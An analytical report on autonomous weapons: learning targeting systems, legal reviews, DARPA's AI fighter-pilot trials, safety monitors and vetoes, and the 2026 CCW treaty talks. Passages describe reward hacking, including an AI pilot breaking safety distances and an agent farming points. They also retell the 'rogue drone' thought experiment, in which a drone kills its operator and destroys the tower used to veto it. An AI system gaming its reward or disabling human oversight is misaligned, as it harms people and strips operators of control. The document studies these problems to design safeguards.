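The simplest choice is to freeze the whole weapon before use. The reviewers' evidence then still applies to the program in the field, and investigators can examine the same version after an accident. But a frozen classifier can't adapt to the enemy. If enemy crews fit their trucks with metal cages or new camouflage, it will keep missing the trucks until somebody replaces it. Its failure rate may also rise because other conditions change. For example, a classifier tested before an evacuation may encounter farm trailers full of furniture that resemble nothing in the trials.

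An army can recover some of the lost flexibility by collecting data in the field and retraining at its base. The drones send back recordings, engineers train a new version and test it, lawyers review any change that affects targeting, and the drones receive another frozen program. This may take a night or several months, depending mainly on the testing and review. Loitering munitions destroy their recordings when they strike, so they have to transmit the data first, and an enemy may jam or detect the transmission.

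Retraining also leaves some things unproved. Field recordings seldom show who was in a vehicle, so engineers may train the new version on the old one's mistakes. A version that recognises caged trucks may have become worse at recognising ambulances, and reviewers will discover this only if they repeat the old tests along with the new ones. They also need vehicles the developers have not seen for some trials, because developers who know the test set can produce a version that does well on it but badly elsewhere.

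Another possibility is to freeze target selection and let functions such as navigation continue to learn. A drone could learn that it survives longer if it flies below a ridge, while the software that identifies trucks stays exactly as the reviewers approved it. This preserves much of the military value of learning, particularly where the enemy keeps moving its air defences.

But changes in how the drone navigates can affect how well its classifier works. If the reviewers tested the classifier on pictures taken from above, and the drone has learned to approach at treetop height, the classifier now receives images of trucks from the side. Its parameters have not changed, but the failure rate measured in testing no longer applies. Learned navigation could also take the drone over a village that the planners expected it to avoid. Reviewers would therefore have to set limits on height, angle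 and area, and engineers would have to keep the weapon within them during flight.

An army that insists on letting a weapon learn target selection in the field could set thresholds that trigger a new review. It would be better to base these on tests of the weapon's behaviour than on how many parameters have changed, because small changes can have large effects. Before an update took effect, the weapon could run the new version on several thousand stored pictures and reject the update if the answer changed from "do not strike" to "strike" for any civilian vehicle. The weapon would keep using the approved version until the update passed.

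This check would catch the bus error if the stored set included that model of bus. It would provide no evidence about vehicles missing from the set, so a weapon that updates itself thousands of times may eventually learn an error that the check misses. The check also takes computing power that a small munition may lack. If the thresholds are strict, the weapon will reject much of what it learns, and the army will gain little over retraining at base.

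If a weapon chooses targets among civilian traffic, freezing it and retraining it at base seems the best of these options. This is slower, but reviewers can examine each version before it is used. The arithmetic also supports Lundgren and Wood's doubts that learning weapons could pass the required testing, at least for weapons with many updates and no firm limit on what those updates can change. Learning in the field is easier to defend for navigation within fixed limits, or for weapons used where no civilians or civilian objects are present.

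### How states carry out reviews

More than 170 states are parties to Additional Protocol I, but Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons. The United States and Israel carry out reviews although they have not joined the protocol. The United States does so as policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law. The ICRC argues that every state must review its weapons because the Geneva Conventions oblige states to ensure respect for IHL. Buchan agrees that this obligation requires a review before a weapon reaches the battlefield, but he considers it narrower than Article 36, which also covers earlier stages such as study and development.

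A state that buys a weapon has to do its own legal review, even if the seller or another government has already declared the weapon lawful. This matters for AI because the buyer's roads, climate and enemies may differ from those in the seller's tests. The buyer may also need information about the training data that the seller would rather keep secret.

States usually keep their reviews confidential for national security reasons, so outsiders can rarely tell how rigorous they are, or whether any government has approved a weapon that learns its targets in the field. Some governments do publish their review procedures. In its April 2024 guide, Australia says it will review AWS throughout their life, including in service. Britain has said since 2016 that any change in a system's use or capability will lead to a further review.

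The US Army already has difficulty keeping up with the changes that people make to weapons. McKee and Colclough (2025), in *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, explain that when soldiers substantially change a weapon's intended use or anticipated effects, its legal opinion becomes invalid and a central office must review the weapon again. Drawing on the war in Ukraine, they argue that this office cannot keep pace with innovation at the front, which autonomous programming has made easier. Weapons that changed their own targeting software would add to the office's workload.

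Reviews closer to the front would be faster, and Buchan accepts that commanders can conduct them with their legal advisers. But he warns that for AI systems, they may lack the technical knowledge or have no way to consult experts who have it. A legal adviser at a brigade headquarters might be able to judge whether a new camera mount matters, but someone would have to run tests before the adviser could judge what a neural network has recently learned.

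## AI fighter pilots: keeping a learned system within set limits

Because it is hard to judge what a network has learned, engineers also try to set limits on what it can do that hold regardless of its learning. Meeting Sassòli's condition that a weapon must not do what its makers did not want depends on these limits holding. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has tried such limits on fighter aircraft in its Air Combat Evolution programme, which put AI pilots trained by machine learning into simulators and then into a real jet.

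### The simulated dogfights of 2020

Eight teams entered AI pilots in DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, a simulated F-16 dogfighting contest that ended in August 2020. The winning agent came from Heron Systems, a small company in Maryland. According to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), it beat the other companies' agents and then won 5–0 against an experienced Air Force pilot with the call sign Banger. The Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative newsroom, reports that Banger never fired a shot.

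Heron's agent won most of its fights against other programs by turning to meet its opponent head-on, firing its gun as the two aircraft closed, and veering away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. Human pilots avoid this tactic, and US training rules normally forbid it, along with coming within 500 feet of another aircraft. The rules exist to prevent accidents, but they also make sense in war, because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the debris.

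The score exaggerates how well the agent would have done in real combat. Aviation Today (2020) pointed out that it had perfect information about the state of both aircraft, which no pilot has in a war. The contest rules also barred the agents from learning during the tournament, so Banger was fighting a fixed system that had learned the head-on attack before the first fight.

### What the reward leaves out

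Heron trained its agent by reinforcement learning, using a numerical reward to stand in for what people wanted. The Air Force wants a pilot to win, bring the aircraft home and avoid colliding with a colleague during an exercise. If the reward counts only aircraft shot down and aircraft lost, an attack that avoids a collision by 100 feet scores as well as one that avoids it by a mile, and training favours whichever wins more often. The agent may then break the 500-foot rule because nobody has given it that rule. The Washington Times (2024) reports that developers had not yet trained the simulator's AI to follow the rules that keep pilots safe.

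Designers may leave out a limit because it seems too obvious to mention. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme, said that the early simulations had no rules on how "not to break the airplane", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. A student pilot already knows to avoid this, but in a simulator without structural damage, an agent receives no penalty for a turn that would tear a real aircraft apart. Engineers added the missing limits before the software flew a real jet.

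The same problem is behind a "rogue drone" story that spread around the world in 2023. The story was a thought experiment, but many news outlets reported it as a simulation that the US Air Force had run. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a drone that earned points for destroying air-defence missile sites. Its operator sometimes forbade a strike, which deprived it of points, so it killed the operator. After further training in which it lost points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower the operator was using to stop it. Hamilton said afterwards that he had misspoken, and the Air Force denied running any such test.

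The story is therefore not evidence about any real weapon, though the reasoning behind it is partly sound. A drone could learn this behaviour by trial and error only if the simulator contained an operator, a tower, and a way to attack them, rather than just missile sites.

The story also shows why a flawed reward is hard to fix. Suppose the designers gave the drone as many points for a strike the operator called off as for one the drone carried out. The drone would then gain nothing by silencing the operator, but it could earn points by proposing bad strikes that the operator was sure to forbid.

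### From the simulator to the air

The X-62A is a modified F-16 that software can fly with two pilots on board. AI agents first flew it in early December 2022, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). In September 2023, one of them fought a human pilot in another F-16 over California, in what DARPA calls the first dogfight of its kind in the air. Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) reports 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights, according to the Air Force's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024).

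Published accounts disagree on some details. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that all 21 flights came before the dogfights and that the aircraft flew at Mach 2. Kohler writes that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour in nose-to-nose engagements. The 1,200 figure is probably their closing speed, with each flying at about 600 miles per hour.

This time the agents had to respect the rules. Colonel James Valpiani, who then commanded the Air Force's test pilot school, told reporters that trust in the programme meant complying with the safety and ethical norms that human pilots learn. The Debrief quotes the school's deputy commandant, Lieutenant Colonel Maryann Karlen, as saying the aircraft came no closer than 2,000 feet in the nose-to-nose engagements, four times the minimum distance in the training rules. Officials would not say who won the dogfights.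 The pilots on board could disengage the AI independently of its software, but Kohler says they never had to do so while dogfighting.

The flights are good evidence that engineers can get a learned pilot to keep a safe distance, which Heron's agent had not done, but much weaker evidence that it will always do so. Even if all 21 flights passed without a breach, a breach rate of up to about 13% per flight would still be plausible under the calculation that reviewers use for a classifier. That calculation also assumes that the same software flew every time, but the team kept changing it. Valpiani said it could even switch between versions of an agent in the air.

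By 2026 such flights had become routine and the next step was combat beyond visual range, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*. In April, agents using an infrared sensor flew the X-62A through 27 interceptions of airborne targets on eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). A parallel project tested safety protocols meant to keep agents within limits set by an operator (Bennet, 2026, *U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School Completes Two Accelerated X-62 VISTA Test*). In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying a standard F-16 fitted with an add-on kit. A pilot on board could take over with a switch. Valpiani, by then a DARPA programme manager, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs and how far people can trust it in war.

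The US Air Force is buying uncrewed aircraft, which it calls Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to fly alongside its crewed fighters. In June 2026 it gave production contracts to Anduril and General Atomics. At the time it wanted more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade, but by September it was planning at least 500 by 2032 (Trevithick, 2026, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*). Anduril's aircraft fired an inert missile at a digital target in July (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*). General Atomics' aircraft fired at a digital target in November. Both aircraft will take part in an exercise in December. DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) reports that the Air Force plans to release only limited details about it.

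The Air Force buys the autonomy software separately from the aircraft so that it can update the software easily (D'Urso, 2026, *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*). Each update needs new tests before use. These aircraft have no safety pilot on board to disengage the software, so the other limits on it matter more.

### Penalties in training

The most direct way to correct a reward is to add what it left out. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent earns 1 point for each fight it wins. A head-on attack wins 80% of fights and ends in a collision in 5% of them. A more patient attack wins 60% and ends in a collision in 0.1%. If the designers deduct *c* points for each collision, the average scores are:

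- head-on attack: 0.80 − 0.05*c*
- patient attack: 0.60 − 0.001*c*

The patient attack scores better only if the penalty *c* is more than about 4.1. Training still favours the head-on attack at a penalty of 3, but at 5 it favours the patient one, by 0.595 to 0.55. If the agent then gets better at veering away, so that only 3% of its head-on attacks end in a collision, their score rises to 0.65 and training favours them again.

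An agent may therefore accept the penalty if breaking the rule gains it more points than it loses. Designers could instead deduct points whenever the agent comes within 500 feet, which is closer to the actual rule. They could also make the penalty very large, but the agent might then learn to avoid fights altogether.

A well-chosen penalty makes breaches less likely in situations that resemble the training, if the simulator records breaches correctly, but it does not guarantee that the system will stay within its limits. Hefron acknowledged that the X-62A flights had revealed gaps between simulated and real tests. A penalty for hitting simulated families also does not help if the weapon's sensors cannot tell a family's truck from an army truck.

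### A monitor outside the learned pilot

A separate monitor can overrule an AI pilot without changing what the AI has learned. Many F-16s already have a simple monitor to stop them from hitting the ground. It compares the aircraft's path with the terrain, and if it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls the nose up, regardless of why the pilot was diving.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a more gradual monitor that they tested on the X-62A. Engineers express each limit as a margin that is positive on the safe side and zero at the limit. For a minimum altitude, the margin is the aircraft's height above that altitude. They also choose a simple backup manoeuvre, here a level turn through 180 degrees. During the flight, a computer repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began this turn immediately. Let *m*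 be the smallest margin along that path. The full definition also requires the aircraft to have completed the turn by the end of the prediction. As long as *m* is positive, the aircraft can still stay within its limits by making the turn.

The monitor then combines the pilot's command with the backup command:

command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × backup command

*λ* = *e*^(−*βm*)

The engineers set how early the monitor intervenes by choosing *β*. With *β* = 1, the monitor's share of control is about 5% when *m* is 3, about half when *m* is 0.7, and 100% when *m* is zero. If *m* falls below zero, *λ* stays at 1. The pilot therefore has almost full control far from the limit and gradually less as the limit gets closer.

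The mathematical guarantee requires little of the pilot's commands beyond some smoothness, so they could come from a neural network with a serious fault, or from one that had changed overnight. This makes a monitor especially useful for systems that learn in the field, because engineers can test the monitor once and keep it fixed while the learned part changes. They would still have to test whatever the monitor does not cover.

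Singletary and colleagues ran 14 test scenarios over five flights in September 2024. In many of them, a pilot tried to cross a boundary on the map or break a limit on minimum altitude, maximum altitude or *g*-forces. The aircraft stayed within the boundary and the altitude limits. The *g*-forces exceeded their limits by fractions of a *g* because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than the model assumed.

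The overshoot shows that the guarantee holds only as far as the real aircraft behaves like the simplified model used in the proof, which treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind. Engineers can allow for the difference by setting a stricter limit than they need. These tests also used a human pilot. The group had tested a related monitor on a neural network trained by reward, but only in simulation, in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024).

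A monitor also works only if a safe action is still available. An aircraft near a boundary can turn around, but a missile two seconds from impact may have no safe manoeuvre left.

### Limits on area and time

To stay inside a boundary on a map, a weapon must be able to determine its position and turn in time. It does not have to recognise anything on the ground. The radius of a level turn is *V*² / (*g* tan *φ*), where *V* is the speed, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *φ* is the angle of bank. For an aircraft banked at 60 degrees, the radius is about 2.4 kilometres at 200 metres per second and 5.3 kilometres at 300 metres per second. If the aircraft is heading straight for the boundary, it has to start turning at least that far away.

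The weapon's estimate of its position must also be reliable. An enemy can jam satellite navigation or send false signals, and if the estimate is wrong by five kilometres, the boundary is effectively shifted by the same distance. A second method of navigation, such as comparing the ground below with stored images, makes such an error less likely but has errors of its own.

A fighter confined to a set area can still fire a missile that lands far outside it, so the limit has to apply to everywhere the missile could hit. Even then, the limit controls only where strikes happen, so it does not protect a family driving along a road inside the area.

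A time limit needs even less information, because a clock works without a data link and an enemy cannot easily interfere with it. A circuit can block launches after noon as long as it and the clock work. To prevent hits after noon as well, the army has to move the cutoff earlier by the missile's flight time. The limit does not restrict what the weapon hits before the cutoff.

### Permitted types of target

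An army can also restrict a weapon to certain types of target, such as fighter aircraft or radars. The weapon can follow such a rule perfectly and still hit an airliner, because its software relies on a classifier to identify fighters, and the classifier can be wrong. The Patriot batteries in 2003 had a rule of this kind, and one of them shot down the Tornado after it met the rule's criteria.

This restriction therefore works only as well as the system can recognise the target, which depends on its sensors. A missile that can home only on radar emissions cannot follow a truck that emits none, however badly its software performs. An infrared sensor like the one in the X-62A tests can detect an aircraft, but heat alone does not show whose it is. The missile tests of 2026 used digital targets, which did not require a person or system to distinguish an enemy from an airliner under wartime conditions.

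"Do not strike civilians" is the most important limit and the hardest to build into a machine. Engineers could express it as a safety margin that a monitor checks, such as the distance from the aim point to the nearest civilian. But the monitor can calculate that distance only for civilians the system has recognised. If the software misses one civilian in a hundred, the calculation leaves that person out, even if the mathematics is sound.

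People can sometimes replace this limit with one that is easier to enforce. If an intelligence officer marks a village on the map, the weapon can avoid it without recognising villagers. The protection then depends on whether the map is still correct, which someone can check before launch. This works better for villages and hospitals than for vehicles, since nobody can mark in advance where a family's truck will be.

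### A human veto

A veto lets a person act on information the machine lacks, such as news of a ceasefire. It prevents a strike if the person knows enough to object and objects in time, and if the machine cannot override the objection.

The X-62A met the last of these conditions because its pilots could disengage the AI independently. The drone in the thought experiment did not, because a veto only affected its score. Engineers can avoid that problem by letting the operator cut off the weapon's release circuit directly, so that any strike command from the learned software has no effect.

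Giving a person enough time to decide is harder. Two aircraft approaching each other at 1,200 miles per hour close a 2,000-foot gap in just over a second. That is too little time for a person to assess a target and veto a shot, so any useful veto has to come earlier, when there may be less information.

With nobody on board, the veto also depends on a radio link, which the enemy can jam. If the weapon may fire unless someone objects, jamming removes the veto. Requiring someone to approve the target first is safer for civilians, but it lets the enemy prevent the strike by jamming the link. Armies that expect heavy jamming therefore have a strong reason to let the weapon fire without approval, even though people are least able to correct it under those conditions.

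### Self-deactivation

A self-deactivating weapon makes itself harmless after a certain event, such as the end of a time limit or the loss of its radio link. The CCW's amended protocol on mines already requires this of anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery. No more than 10% of them may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and each must have a backup that deactivates it, so that no more than one in a thousand still works as a mine after 120 days.

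In these figures, deactivation is a mechanism with a failure rate that testers can measure. It is most reliable when it depends on a simple physical device that the learned software cannot influence. For example, a battery that runs down will disarm an electrical fuse whatever the software has learned.

Designers still have to choose the right event to trigger the shutdown. A mechanism triggered only by a timer will not respond to a column of refugees, which the weapon would have to be able to recognise. An aircraft that switched itself off would crash, so it has to disarm its weapons while still flying, then return to base or come down somewhere safe. Its flight software must therefore keep working after the attack is over.

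### No will of its own

Conroy (2024), in *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argues that the fear of uncontrollable weapons rests on a mistake about machines. She calls autonomous weapons "extensions of human will" and says that people design, develop, deploy and control them all. If a machine performs badly, in her view, people have failed to build, test or limit it properly. She adds that some of the most shocking harm to civilians in recent wars has arguably come from AI that did exactly what its users asked. The limits described here would not prevent such harm, because they only keep a weapon within its users' wishes.

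Conroy is right that a weapon needs no will of its own to be dangerous, and her view is a good reason to hold people responsible. But people can build something without foreseeing what it will do. In autumn 2025 the test pilot school and Lockheed Martin flew the X-62A with agents that had learned to evade missiles in simplified simulations. Aerospace America reports that one agent turned left by banking right and pushing the nose over, so that the two people on board floated out of their seats. A human pilot would have banked left and pulled. Engineers had built the simulator, designed the training and selected the agent, but nobody had chosen that manoeuvre. In tests in 2026, advanced AI models likewise sometimes exceeded the bounds that people had set for them.

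The crew were still in control during the strange turn, because they had set safety parameters beforehand and would take over if an agent exceeded them. They did not need to predict each manoeuvre. Conroy herself says that people must understand an autonomous weapon's parameters and be able to vouch for how it behaves once they can no longer intervene. An officer with a tested monitor and reliable position data could vouch that an aircraft will stay on one side of a river, however oddly it flies. To vouch that it will spare the civilians on that side, the officer would also need good evidence of how well it recognises them there.

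## The Geneva talks: which autonomy states would forbid

No treaty yet specifies how much evidence of that kind an officer needs before launching an autonomous weapon. Since 2014, states have been discussing in Geneva whether to write one and which kinds of autonomy it should forbid altogether.

They do this under the CCW, adopted in 1980. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, describes it as a framework convention with five protocols, each covering one category of weapon, such as blinding lasers. A protocol binds only the states that accept it. But the parties decide by consensus, so a government that would never join a protocol on AWS can stop the others from negotiating one there. The others could negotiate elsewhere, as many states did in the 1990s to ban anti-personnel mines, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined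 that ban. An agreement in Geneva would have the consent of the major military powers, but because it needs that consent, it may not restrict them much.

The parties first agreed to discuss AWS in 2013, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Experts met informally from 2014, and a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) took over in 2017, two years before the Guiding Principles. In 2023 the parties asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which meant drafting the contents of an agreement without settling whether it would be legally binding. The group met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026, working from a "rolling text" that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising.

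### China's five conditions

In a working paper of July 2022, China proposed to prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. An unacceptable weapon has five characteristics. It is lethal, it carries out its whole task in the "absence of human intervention and control", and nobody can terminate it once it has started. It kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets". It also evolves, learning from its surroundings and expanding its abilities in a way "exceeding human expectations". In 2018, China had listed the same five characteristics to describe lethal autonomous weapons in general.

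The paper presents these as characteristics that unacceptable weapons share, so a weapon presumably must have all five to be unacceptable. Having only one, such as lethality, can hardly be enough, because every rifle is lethal.

| | Lethal | No human control during the task | Nobody can terminate it | Kills regardless of target | Learns beyond expectations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mine | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless it can deactivate itself | Yes, anyone's weight sets it off | No |
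| Loitering munition with no data link | Yes | Yes | Yes, until its fuel runs out | No, it follows a target profile | No |
| Patriot battery in automatic mode | Yes | No, a crew is watching | No | No | No |
| Munition with a data link that learns its targets in the field | Yes | Possibly | No | No | Possibly |

The mine comes closest, meeting four of the five conditions. No weapon known to be in service meets them all, and an army seems to have little reason to want one that did, since it could kill the army's own soldiers as readily as the enemy's. The fourth condition, that the weapon kills regardless of its target, is enough to make a weapon indiscriminate and therefore already illegal under IHL, so a prohibition that required all five would outlaw nothing that is lawful today.

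A reviewer could not apply the condition on learning, because nobody knows before deployment whether a weapon will exceed expectations. An army could also say that it expected the weapon to change in surprising ways, and then almost nothing the weapon learned would count as exceeding its expectations. A rule that the weapon's method of selecting targets must not change after activation would be easier to check.

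The weapons China considers acceptable may be highly autonomous, but they always remain under human control, and people can suspend them at any time. A munition with no data link is neither acceptable nor unacceptable under China's definitions, because nobody can suspend it but it does not attack everything it meets. Much of the dispute in Geneva is about weapons like this, and the Chinese paper does not settle what should happen to them.

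A stricter reading would treat the last three conditions as alternatives, banning any lethal weapon outside human control that nobody can stop, that strikes regardless of target, or that evolves beyond expectations. This would be a serious restriction and would cover both the mine and the munition, but the paper's wording gives little support for this reading.

### The ICRC's two bans

Since 2021, the ICRC has proposed that states ban AWS whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and AWS that target people. A munition that learned its targets in the field could fall under the first ban even if an operator could switch it off. For all other AWS, the ICRC wants limits on the types of target, on the area, duration and scale of use, and on the situations of use, chiefly by restricting the weapons to places without civilians. It also wants a person to supervise the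 weapon and be able to intervene in time.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives several reasons for the ban on anti-personnel weapons. The ICRC finds it difficult to envisage realistic combat in which these weapons would not create a significant risk of violations, since a person who triggers one may be a civilian, or may be wounded, sick or surrendering. It also warns that criminals or armed groups might acquire the weapons, and that the police, for example, might use them outside war. Human rights law lets the police use force only as a last resort, and a weapon triggered by a person's presence could hardly meet that requirement.

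The proposed clause would prohibit weapons designed or used to be triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", words close to the legal definition of an anti-personnel mine. The prohibition depends on what triggers the weapon rather than whom it kills, so a munition that recognises tanks would remain lawful even though it kills the crew. This is because a tank stays a military objective, while a soldier can stop being a lawful target by surrendering.

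This ban would conflict with Wood's view that the attacker must send the small drone that recognises uniforms into the command centre, because a guided bomb would kill more civilians. Under the ICRC's clause, the drone would be illegal and the attacker might be left with the bomb. The ICRC could reply that armies will seldom know a drone's error rate as well as Wood supposes, and that once they own such drones they will not use them only against command centres. That is a reasonable argument for a general rule, but the rule may still lead to more deaths in some attacks.

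The ICRC would also restrict AWS to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. It illustrates the danger with a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but is carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes. Under this restriction, the officer could not send an AWS after the utility trucks, whatever its error rate, because a utility truck is military only through its use.

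### What the experts adopted on 4 September 2026

The experts adopted their report by consensus on the last day of their mandate. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), the meeting actually ended in the early hours of 5 September, after the chair proposed that they "stop the clock". The report contains the elements from which states might make a treaty, but it is not itself a treaty and creates no legal duties.

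The chair explained in the UN transcript that whether the elements cover a weapon depends on what it is capable of, not on its purpose or main function. A quadcopter that its crew always flies by hand would therefore count if it could also find and kill somebody by itself. He distinguished between a class of targets, from which the system chooses, and a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation, that the attackers have identified themselves. A weapon that can attack only such a group seems to fall outside the characterisation, much as it counts as semi-autonomous under US policy. It is less clear whether the characterisation covers a swarm that an operator sends at one formation of tanks but that could also find and choose other tanks by itself.

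Earlier drafts covered only "functionally integrated" components, whereas the final version covers components "operating together". The chair said the meaning was the same, but the lawyer Aurel Sari doubts this in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). In a military network, one sensor may detect a target, a second may confirm it and a separate weapon may strike it, in combinations that change from hour to hour. Sari thinks the new wording could subject sensors that are not weapons to Article 36 review, and finds it unclear whether states intended this.

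#### Human judgement and control

The adopted text requires control and human judgement to ensure that the use of these weapons complies with the law. Human Rights Watch (2026) reported that, in the version before the experts that week, this involved a responsible chain of command, the ability to deactivate the weapon, and limits on factors such as the type of target, area, time and number of engagements. At a later meeting, In den Bosch said that the final text still specifies how people exercise control (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*).

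The experts cut some of the draft's content during the talks. The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would have had states restrict the weapons to a defined perimeter and to "military objects", which the ICRC understood as military objectives by nature. That restriction was gone by July. In the final week the experts also removed the reference to ethical considerations and, according to Human Rights Watch, narrowed the scope from all international law to IHL. They also removed references to design and development, which matters most for states outside Additional Protocol I, such as the United States and Türkiye, because Article 36 already obliges the protocol's parties to review weapons they are developing.

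The word order also changed, from "human judgement and control" in the December draft to "control and human judgment", the phrase both the chair and Türkiye used in September. In the new order, "human" no longer clearly describes "control", so a state might argue that a device can supply the control. Türkiye also said for the record that it understood the phrase to set no new legal standard and not to require constant direct human control. The United States and the ICRC could therefore both accept the text and still disagree about how closely a person must judge each attack.

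#### Learning after activation

In the December draft, states were to ensure that a weapon could not "significantly" modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". The word "significantly" weakened this rule, because a small change to a weapon's neural network can greatly change what the weapon hits. The later, stricter version that Human Rights Watch supported allowed only a human to change the target and mission parameters.

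According to the UN transcript, Türkiye said on the final afternoon that it understood paragraph 36(d) to allow autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a person had authorised. This resembles the compromise of freezing target selection while letting a drone learn how to fly.

The effect of such a rule depends heavily on what counts as a parameter. Suppose the officer authorises strikes on military trucks and the weapon, while learning over the road, begins to classify a model of bus as a military truck. If the parameter is the officer's instruction, the weapon has not changed it, because it is still looking for military trucks. The rule would prevent dangerous learning only if the target profile counts as a parameter, since that is what the weapon has changed without permission. Future negotiators should write that interpretation into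 the text.

The December draft also called for a legal review of any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. It did not limit this to modifications made by engineers, so a state that took it seriously could hardly let a weapon rewrite its own targeting software in flight, since no lawyer could review the change in time.

#### Predictability

The July draft addressed predictability twice, as the ICRC explains. Paragraph 32 prohibited using a weapon if its effects in an attack could not be "anticipated and limited" as IHL requires. Paragraph 39(c) required the weapon's operation to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

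All four of those terms had been removed by the time the experts adopted the text. Human Rights Watch says that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening widely supported provisions. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised draft circulated on 3 September, the day before adoption.

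Losing "predictable" and "reliable" may make less difference than it seems, because IHL already forbids attacks whose effects nobody can limit. In den Bosch also said the adopted measures rest on a requirement that people can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. Losing "traceable" and "explainable" is more serious, since no existing rule plainly requires a weapon to record why it fired. A treaty without such a requirement would not oblige an army to keep a copy of a learning weapon's parameters, which investigators need after an accident.

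#### Who bears responsibility

The December draft states that IHL imposes obligations on states, parties to armed conflict and individuals, "not on machines". It also repeats the 2019 principle that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. It requires states to investigate incidents that may involve violations, and says they should give operators training and interfaces they can understand. A delegation singled out the accountability passage for praise in the final session, according to a United Nations transcript, and the chair lists measures on responsibility among those the experts adopted.

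These provisions would not close the responsibility gap. Under the December draft, people would be accountable only "in accordance with applicable international law", and the draft did not require states to compensate victims when nobody had broken a rule.

Not all governments accept that the elements change anything. Türkiye said that "must" in the text reflects duties each state already has, and that a state that has not joined Additional Protocol I does not take on any of that treaty's duties by agreeing to the text.

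### The Review Conference of November 2026

The experts left the next step to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 to produce a draft protocol that year. In late October, Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee responsible, proposed a slower timetable of 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028. Løvold (2026) notes in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Schialer's proposal also called for a "draft protocol", and that 163 countries had just voted for a UN resolution on the subject.

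The conference ended in the early hours of Saturday 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to Jurist, a legal news service, the parties instead gave the group of experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The experts are to recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, and the parties will choose between them when the drafting is finished. That choice will again need consensus, so a state that blocked the mandate in 2026 can also block a binding protocol in 2028.

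The United States opposed a treaty mandate and preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing IHL already governs the weapons. Its delegate had said in September that he saw no convincing case for further restrictions and that the weapons could reduce harm. He had also said that each state should choose its own forms of human control. Türkiye had said that the experts' work should not lead to a binding instrument. China had asked only for a mandate that everyone could accept.

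On the other side, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count halfway through the conference. Jurist describes the 98 more cautiously, as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one. Many of these states argued that existing law was not designed for automated targeting decisions. Austria added that without common rules, every government would interpret the law in its own way, and that another mandate only to discuss the weapons would resolve nothing.

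Russia is right that IHL applies to these weapons, but that is a weak reason to refuse a protocol. IHL applied to blinding lasers too, and states still adopted a protocol on them. The supporters' complaint that the law is too vague is stronger than their suggestion that it was made for something else. An officer using an autonomous weapon already has to take feasible precautions, but no treaty specifies how long the weapon may fly or whether it may learn on the way.

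Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward", according to a press release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The ICRC regretted that the parties had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

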